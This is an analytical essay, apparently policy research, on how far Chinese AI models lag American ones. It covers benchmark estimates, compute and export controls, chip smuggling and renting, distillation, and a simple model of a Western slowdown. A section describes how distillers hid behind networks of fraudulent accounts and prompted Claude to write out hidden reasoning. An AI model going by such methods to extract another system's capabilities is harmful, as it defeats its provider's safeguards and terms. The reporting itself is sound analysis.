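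American companies also released new models that autumn, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series and, on 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis ranked first. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which in late October was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index with 55 points, two more than GPT-6 Astra, according to a South Korean report (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로*). OpenAI's new series was therefore not enough by itself to restore the American lead on this index.

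The gap between Moonshot's models and the top closed models had grown by December. In September, Kimi K3 was within three points of Fable 5, according to Cross's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. K3.1 Pro also scored two points less than K3, the model it replaced, which would be surprising if the scale were the same, so the scale may have changed. But a new scale is unlikely to explain a gap about four times as large.

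EconoTimes also reports the most recent estimate of the lag in months. K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model on Progress Index v1 within 93 days. A lag of about three months is compatible with a gap of 11 or 12 points if the frontier had just jumped, because the lag is measured from the model that K3.1 Pro matched, while the gap is measured against the newest models. K3.1 Pro was at least five weeks old by 4 December, so the lag on that index was already more than four months unless a better Chinese model had replaced it.

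It is harder to judge how far Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is behind the frontier. China Daily reported that the model's Flash version was the third most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. But people also choose models for their price, so usage is weak evidence of how capable a model is. The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the general gap at two to three months.

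### Shrinking, steady or growing?

| Date | Lag in months | What it compares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Chinese and American models on the ECI | Epoch AI |
| Around January 2026 | about 7 | Open Chinese models on FrontierMath | Aigazine |
| April 2026 | about 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's benchmarks | CAISI |
| January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 with a stricter rule | Open and closed models on the ECI | Epoch AI |
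| July 2026 | 4 to 7 | Two open Chinese models at hacking | AISI |
| July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Kimi K3 on an estimated ECI | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | 6 to 18 | Judgement of DeepSeek's founder | Li |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 | Judgement of Zhang Yaqin | China Daily |
| October 2026 | 3 to 6 | Judgement of DeepSeek's researchers | The News International |
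| December 2026 | about 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on Progress Index v1 | EconoTimes |

The drop from the first row to the last is weak evidence of a trend, because almost every row uses a different measure. Comparisons on a single measure are more informative. On the ECI, the lag fell from as much as 14 months to about eight just before Kimi K3, and then to about five. In hacking, it fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, before the American jump of April 2026 had its effect. The gap also narrowed a lot in Arena votes and in Bloomberg's benchmark scores, but on the Artificial Analysis index it seems to have grown in the last months of 2026.

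The evidence suggests that the lag shrank a lot up to 2025 and has since stayed between roughly four and eight months on broad measures. The three-month estimate from December is a little below that range, but it is one result on one scale. There is no good evidence yet that the lag is shrinking toward zero.

The capability gap may not have shrunk since 2024, even though the lag in months has. At the old pace of about six ECI points a year, a 14-month lag equaled about seven points. In the spring of 2026, the average gap between open and closed models was eight points. The lag in months fell mainly because American developers now gain the same number of points in about half the time. Chinese developers had to speed up just as much to avoid falling further behind.

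All these figures compare models that people outside the companies can test. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, warned early in 2026 that the gap might really be widening, because American companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, according to Epoch's data. If the announced model was already as good as the released one, any Chinese model that matched o3 was almost four months further behind than it would appear when measured from the release date.

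But unreleased models change the trend in the gap only if companies hold models back for longer than before. A constant two-month delay adds two months to every estimate, old and new. The known delays don't show a steady increase, since o3 took almost four months to reach customers and Mythos Preview took six weeks from its first use inside Anthropic. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, though, and the data omit models that companies never release. For Kimi K3, a six-week American delay would increase the estimated lag from about five months to about six and a half, minus however long Moonshot had K3 before launching it.

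## How much of the gap comes from computing power?

China has roughly a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States. Chinese developers often give this as the main reason they are behind, as DeepSeek's founder did in July 2026. The deficit is large enough to explain the whole lag, and it is harder to explain why the lag isn't longer.

### Three uses for the same chips

Developers use compute to train models, run experiments, and serve finished models to people and programs. A shortage harms each of these uses differently.

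Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, usually for weeks or months. A developer with fewer chips has to train a smaller model or train for longer. But it can also divert chips from other work to one large run, so its best model may be better than its total chip supply suggests.

Researchers test changes to a model's design and training at a smaller scale before the main training run. With fewer chips, they test fewer ideas and find the good ones later. They can make up for some of this by reading other companies' research or distilling their models.

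A chip shortage shows most clearly in how many users a country can serve. Every running copy of a model occupies chips, so serving twice as many users takes roughly twice as many chips. If two countries have models with identical test scores and running costs, but one has seven times the chips, it can run about seven times as many copies. Extra copies used to mean mainly more customers. Now that models carry out long tasks on their own, extra copies also mean more programming, hacking and AI research. Estimates of the gap in months don't include this difference.

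### How much compute each country has

Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's top arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100, an American chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that this ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is. The measure probably overstates how useful Chinese chips are, because their software is less mature.

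Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies owned, but that count leaves out smuggled chips. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put China's share of AI supercomputer performance at 15%, but it covered only a small part of the world's machines, so the drop from 15% to 10% may not be real.

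China has plenty of buildings and electricity. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects China to have over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2026, against 56 in the United States (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*). That is more than two-fifths of the American total, though much of China's capacity serves ordinary computing rather than AI. The Chinese figure is uncertain, since published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

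Chips are the weak point of China's AI data centres. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated from satellite images that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

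American developers also have far more money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *US vs China*, an unofficial dashboard that draws on Stanford's AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure excludes state money, which matters more in China, but state money would have to be enormous to close a 23-to-one gap.

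### Huawei, SMIC and the memory problem

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei will make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%. These estimates leave out other chipmakers, including Google and Amazon in the United States and smaller companies such as Cambricon in China.

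One cause is manufacturing. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese company TSMC will fit 224 million into the same area for Nvidia's next chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

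The tighter limit for now is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch expects the companies to use them up in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 would contain Chinese HBM. Half would use slower memory, which suits some of the work of answering users but little else.

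Even 240,000 may be too many. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, though Huawei was shipping its own from a source it didn't name. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that Huawei moved its next training chip forward by nine months at its September conference, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

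Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei would then be producing about a million H100-equivalents a year. Measured by memory bandwidth, its output would reach about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic for serving users, so the shortage may ease first for that use.

### The controls in December 2026

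The United States restricted sales of all advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which amounted to a ban. The department reversed course in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself.

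The H200 is a larger concession, because it computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, asked senators to keep the H200 out of China. In his written testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he also praised the Trump administration for ruling out sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's more powerful generation of chips. The government has since adopted a policy for licensing H200 exports. One condition, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, is that exporters show the sales won't reduce the capacity available to American customers.

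The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. It is unclear how many have arrived. In April, Epoch called the effect of the looser rules on legal shipments uncertain.

Controls on chipmaking have stayed stricter, though China can still get some older lithography machines and have them serviced. Until new limits came in the autumn of 2026, the law covered sales but not remote use, so renting American chips in other countries was generally legal.

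### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips in cases from indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated the size of the Chinese black market from the number of sellers and how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000. The results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch allowed that anywhere from 10% to 80% of diverted chips might have come to light.

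A few large cases make up most of the known total. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. At Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, about 50,000 imported Nvidia chips seemed to be missing from its data centres. Trade records offer separate evidence. Epoch AI noted in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

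Renting may now be the bigger channel. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing a report in the South China Morning Post, puts China's use of foreign cloud services at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's whole output for that year. The 2027 figure is a forecast made before the new limits had much effect.

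| Compute | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips China bought legally or made, to end of 2025 | about 1.2 million | implied by Epoch AI |
| Chips smuggled into China, to end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| Foreign chips China rents in 2026 | about 1 million | ServerNews |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | Epoch AI |

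### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The best-known argument for tighter controls is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. It claims that Chinese developers have the talent, data and energy to compete, but that a lack of compute holds them back. They have stayed close, it argues, by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If the United States closed those routes, it might "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

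In the paper's first scenario, Washington closes the loopholes and keeps the controls in place. By 2028 American models are one to two years ahead, and China won't match that year's big advances until 2029 or 2030. Democratic countries set the rules for AI and have some time to do so. In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls. Chinese models are then only months behind, and China may gain more from them because it adopts AI faster in its economy and military. Cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

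The paper calls compute decisive because the advantage is supposed to grow. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. Once AI does much of the research, extra chips can also run extra AI researchers. The paper cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the restrictions. The figure therefore assumes the policy Anthropic wants and doesn't measure the current gap.

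Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter export controls on chips. It competes with Chinese developers for customers, and American companies can buy the chips that don't go to China. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, found that chip production had become a binding limit on how fast anyone could build. Anthropic has lobbied Congress for tighter controls, and Amodei includes them in his case for pacing. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it makes money on every chip it is allowed to export. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to check its numbers, and the ones on Huawei hold up, because Epoch AI reached nearly the same result.

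### Have the controls worked?

Opponents argue that export controls push Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently and to buy Chinese chips, and that these purchases give companies like Huawei the money and experience to improve. On this view, selling Nvidia chips to China would keep the country dependent on them.

The history of the lag supports their case. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts in 2022 put the American lead at three years or more. By July 2026, after better algorithms and a fast-follower strategy, it had seemingly shrunk to weeks. The broad measures showed a longer lag than that, and the three-year figure was a judgement rather than a measurement. Still, anyone who expected the controls to widen the gap between models by 2026 was wrong.

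Chinese chips have advanced too. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that they had taken more than half of the Chinese market by July 2026, though Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June, entirely on Chinese hardware, and that the model was soon among the three most used on OpenRouter. Meituan says it used 50,000 chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

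Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market is weak evidence that the export controls have backfired. Huawei can gain share simply because Nvidia sells less, and its growth in 2026 depends partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. It is also unclear whether selling American chips would have held Huawei back. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that Beijing would restrict imports anyway to protect demand for Chinese chips. Beijing did roughly that with Nvidia's H20. China's big state programmes for the chip industry also began years before the controls.

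The efficiency argument is partly right, but the controls don't account for all the efficiency gains. American companies are short of chips too, so they have much the same reason to use them efficiently. Better algorithms also help whoever has more hardware. And Chinese models aren't consistently more efficient, as Kimi K3 showed.

A rough calculation shows how much these other factors must narrow the gap. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a slower rate for recent chip sales, about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, the United States had China's present amount of compute 20 to 26 months ago. If model quality depended only on how many chips a country had, Chinese models would be about two years behind, but most broad estimates put them four to eight months behind. Rented chips explain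 a little of the difference. Even if they raised China's share of compute from 10% to 15%, the expected lag would be at least 16 months.

Part of the rest arises because a national total is a poor guide to how much compute the best developers use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that a lot of the world's AI compute is outside the top labs. American chips used to recommend videos, for example, don't add to the American lead in frontier models. The remainder presumably comes from skill and from what Chinese developers learn from American models, and nobody has a good way to separate the two.

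The calculation gives some support to Anthropic's forecast, since a lag of 12 to 24 months is about what the chip gap would produce if Chinese developers lost their other ways of keeping up. But the forecast is difficult to test against the record so far, because supporters of controls can attribute any narrow gap to loopholes and opponents can attribute it to Chinese ingenuity. The next year or two should be more informative because the foreign memory is nearly gone and renting is harder. The delays at Z.ai in November are early evidence for Anthropic's side, though chips were only part of the cause.

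### What the shortage means for a slowdown

A lack of compute probably would not stop Chinese developers from reaching the level at which Western ones slowed down. Epoch AI compares the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents with what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. China's total stock was then nearly three times that size. It is spread across dozens of Chinese companies that train their own models, but a few of them could rent what they needed, or the government could make companies pool their chips. That level would also become easier to reach over time, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match it.

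Chinese developers would find it much harder to go well beyond that level on their own. Horinger's figures imply that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei would need more than a year of production at its 2028 rate to fill one such site, leaving none for other customers. So the shortage should keep Chinese developers below the recent American pace until at least 2028, provided the controls stay in place. How long the shortage lasts after that depends on memory supply. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but enough for several sites the size of Colossus 2. Three million H200s, or 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents, would bring that date forward by years.

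The American lead in chips could outlast a pause in training. If Western companies trained new models more slowly but kept building data centres, they would still have several times China's compute when they sped up again. In the meantime, they could use the extra chips for safety research or to run more copies of existing models.

If a slowdown made Western developers buy fewer chips, Nvidia would look for other customers and could more easily show that exports to China took nothing away from American buyers, a condition for selling the H200 there. A slowdown could therefore weaken the limit on Chinese compute unless Washington tightened the export rules at the same time.

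## How do copied outputs and downloadable models narrow the gap?

Chinese developers stay closer to the American frontier than would be expected from their chips alone, partly because they learn from other companies' models. They train their own models on the outputs of closed models, which is called distillation, and they download open-weight models and build on them.

### How distillation works

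Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. In the simplest version, a developer sends the teacher thousands of questions, throws away the bad answers and trains the student to produce the good ones. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described doing this with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. A cheaper OpenAI model translated the answers, and the researchers used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

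A student model learns more from its teacher's reasoning than from the final answer. American companies often hide their models' full reasoning, so distillers try to recover it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Identifying the better attempts is easy for a sum and hard for an essay. Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Because the student writes the answers itself, they could become better than the teacher's own, as long as the teacher can still grade them accurately.

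Customers of a closed model get less information from it than its owner can. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, such as 60%, 30% and 10% for three words. A developer who has the weights can train a student model on all three probabilities, while a customer usually sees only the word the model picked. For this reason, scaling01 says that "real" distillation requires access to the model itself, though using a stronger model as a judge can also count.

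Distillation is cheap because the student's developer skips most of the failed experiments that went into the teacher. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Anthropic says it caught three Chinese developers making 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is probably an overestimate, the total would be 160 billion tokens. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission on China, gives an average price of $4.81 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in January 2026. At that price, the exchanges would cost about $770,000. Claude's prices are different, but even at five times that price the total would be under $4 million.

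Distillation can't replace the huge first stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, so 160 billion tokens would be less than half of one per cent of that. Distillation helps most in the later stages, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to write software or use tools.

Distillation also can't supply the chips to run the finished model, or pass on skills that nobody prompted the original model to show. Even the White House accepts that distilled models fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank,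 compared distilled models to pupils taught to pass tests in comments to DW.

### What breaks the rules

Distillation is legal, and AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They can also license others to do the same. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

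A Chinese developer that wants a lot of Claude's output therefore has to hide who it is. It can go through resellers, which run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request may look harmless, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of variations on it, spread over hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill.

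Several AI experts argued in July 2026 that breaking a provider's terms is not necessarily theft, because nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called legitimate distillation "vital" to open innovation but "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" unacceptable (Axios, 2026, *White House draws new AI line on China*).

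### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web. Later that month, Anthropic reported more than 150,000 exchanges with its models by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, Kratsios told federal agencies that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In July, he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3.

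The broadest accusation came in September from three American security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) noted that Z.ai alone had taken billions from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

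China's government called the accusations baseless and the threats of sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW. Its officials were milder in private. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai think the accusations reflect American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

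Moonshot's best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, who joked on X that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days after Fable 5 went public. The interval was 37 days according to scaling01. Neither is long enough to train a frontier model from scratch, but a developer could collect another model's answers in that time and use them in the last stage of training. Anthropic says MiniMax took less than 24 hours to redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model after its release. Xian's joke is a good argument against the idea that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't show that Moonshot used none of Fable's outputs.

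### What the public evidence shows

The most solid evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own papers. Besides the Shanghai project, Reuters found a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. It also found a 2026 paper in which researchers, some of them at Meituan, used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems. These papers show that the practice has spread to industry, but the projects they describe are small.

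Anthropic's evidence of covert querying is specific. The company says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check the records, and the accusation helps Anthropic's case for export controls, since the company argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are. Still, Anthropic names three companies and gives a count for each, and it is probably right about the querying.

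There is much less public evidence of what the developers did with the answers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favors sanctions, conceded in the spring of 2026 that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer. In the September advisory, the agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the querying that distillation was "the critical core", but they did not show what the stolen answers added to any model.

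The agencies' list of models also has problems. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but OpenAI still released GPT-5 after the period they gave. The models Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify. The main accusation could still be true, since the agencies may have classified evidence, but these errors are a reason not to rely on the details.

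### The countermeasures of 2026

Anthropic responded with software to detect distillation, stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and work on making Claude's outputs less useful for training. The agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. That could spoil a student model's training data without alerting its developer, but customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers.

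Because the developers spread their requests over several companies and cloud platforms, no single company sees the whole pattern. American companies began sharing warnings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but by April they were sharing little because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Just Security recommends that the government explicitly permit this sharing, as it did for cybersecurity in 2014.

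The government's measures have moved slowly. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in April, would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and let the president impose sanctions on them. Congress still hadn't passed it in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) argued in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that it would buy the United States time to develop its models safely. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that a smaller bill in October, also bipartisan, proposed federal guidance on defending against distillation.

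The companies' defences seem to have had more effect so far. They were part of the reason Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5.

### How much does distillation contribute?

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neaher also gave most of the credit for Kimi K3 to talent, infrastructure and resources.

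scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the rate of progress. Moonshot and Z.ai have improved faster than American companies on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having fewer chips. Large-scale distillation could explain that, but scaling01 doesn't put much weight on it and lists other explanations. The index covers visible skills that developers can train for directly, and Moonshot and Z.ai are the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, so their rise may partly reflect which companies scaling01 picked.

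Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking than at coding. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would have had few examples of them in its training data. The British and American institutes that tested K3 turned off such safeguards for the American models, so they compared K3 with abilities that customers can hardly access.

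The explanation is plausible, but the hacking scores are weak evidence of distillation because other explanations fit them about as well. Moonshot may have trained K3 less on hacking. Finding and exploiting a flaw also takes a lot of trial and error, which is hard for a company short of chips. Or K3 may just do worse on very hard problems, since it was also well behind on FrontierMath, and no safeguard stops Claude from answering maths questions. On short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched American models only four months older, so if it did learn from models that refuse to hack, that hadn't left it unusually far behind.

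Much of a follower's advantage doesn't depend on querying the leader's models, so it would remain even if distillation stopped. Once OpenAI had shown that models could improve by reasoning at length, other developers knew the idea was worth pursuing and could skip many of the alternatives. They also read published research and try out each other's products.

The best available estimate of distillation's effect comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who thought their lag of three to six months could reach nine without it. Taken literally, this means distillation shortens their lag by about three to six months. The estimate is informal, is from one company and was reported second-hand, but the researchers should know their own methods. The difference in chips alone would put Chinese models at least 16 months behind. On these figures, distillation narrows the gap considerably but explains less than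 half of the difference between that predicted lag and the four to eight months that most broad measures show.

### What open weights add

A developer that distills a closed model has to hide from its owner and work only with the text the model returns. An open-weight model has neither drawback. A developer can run it as often as its chips allow, see the probability of every possible next token, and use it as a teacher or as the starting point for a new model. In 2025, DeepSeek used R1 to teach reasoning to smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. By March 2026, people had built more than 100,000 models from Qwen, according to Luong.

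If Moonshot learns something from Claude and puts it into K3, other Chinese developers can get part of it by downloading K3, without making the same discovery or querying Claude themselves. An analysis by the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, cited by Just Security, found that abilities taken by a few Chinese companies were spreading to others in this way. Sanctions on the original companies would do little to stop that. Anyone outside China can also download the models, including people who want to remove whatever safeguards the models have.

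Chinese companies have several reasons to give their models away. Chinese customers are less willing than others to pay for software, so a company gives up less income by publishing. Openness has helped Chinese AI spread faster abroad. It also suits companies that are short of chips, since customers can run the models on their own hardware. Beijing has backed openness too, because it wants AI used throughout the economy and wants to rely less on foreign technology. Luong leaves open whether China chose this strategy or adapted to having less compute.

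Chinese companies have kept some of their best models closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, but there is little sign of the general retreat from open release that some reports describe. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot published the weights of its flagship, K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. The pressure to close models may grow, because shareholders may object to giving the best ones away. MiniMax is already listed in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek and Moonshot also want to sell shares.

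American companies benefit from Chinese openness too. DeepSeek's R1 helped popularise large "mixture-of-experts" models, which save compute by using only some of their parameters for each word, and Luong describes the design as standard for leading models. In July, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. But as long as Chinese models are weaker, American frontier companies mainly get methods and cheap products from them, while Chinese developers get examples from American models of skills their own models don't yet have.

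### What happens when the leader releases less

Developers who learn from American models could not fully keep their pace during a Western slowdown, because they would have fewer new teachers.

If American companies stopped training better models but kept selling their existing ones, Chinese developers would not feel the effect at once, because they could keep distilling those models until they had roughly caught up. After that, they would have little left to learn from the American models and would have to pay for their own failed experiments. Distillation would help them catch up much more than it would help them take the lead.

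Holding back releases would work faster than slowing down training. A company that keeps a new model to itself gives distillers nothing to copy, while its own researchers can keep using it. scaling01 suspects that this was already happening in July 2026, and that K3 seemed so close partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models they hadn't released. But the company gives up sales, and some of its customers may switch to a Chinese model.

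Either case would only partly slow Chinese developers, because they would still have their own research, the open-weight models already in circulation and whatever chips they could get. A developer that relies heavily on distillation would probably slow down more than one that gets most of its progress from its own experiments.

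## How fast would a Western slowdown use up the lead?

With a lead of seven months, American developers could perhaps work at half speed for a little over two years before Chinese developers caught up, or stop entirely for a little over one year. These figures come from a very simple model and depend heavily on how much of China's progress relies on America's, which nobody has measured.

### A simple model

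The model is an illustration, not a forecast. The American frontier normally advances by one month of progress per month, and Chinese developers follow at the same pace, some months behind. American developers then slow to a speed v, where 1 is the normal pace, 0.5 is half speed and 0 is a full stop. A share s of Chinese progress, the spillover, depends on American progress and slows down with it. The rest carries on as before, so the Chinese speed is

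(1 − s) + s × v

The lead shrinks each month by the Chinese speed minus the American speed, which simplifies to

(1 − s) × (1 − v)

Suppose the lead is seven months, American developers go to half speed, and s is the Chinese slowdown as a fraction of the American one. If s = 0, Chinese developers don't slow down, so the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts 14 months. If s = 0.5, they slow to three-quarters of their normal speed and the lead lasts 28 months. If s = 1, they slow exactly as much as the Americans and never catch up. If American developers stop completely instead, the lead lasts 7 months when s = 0 and 14 months when s = 0.5.

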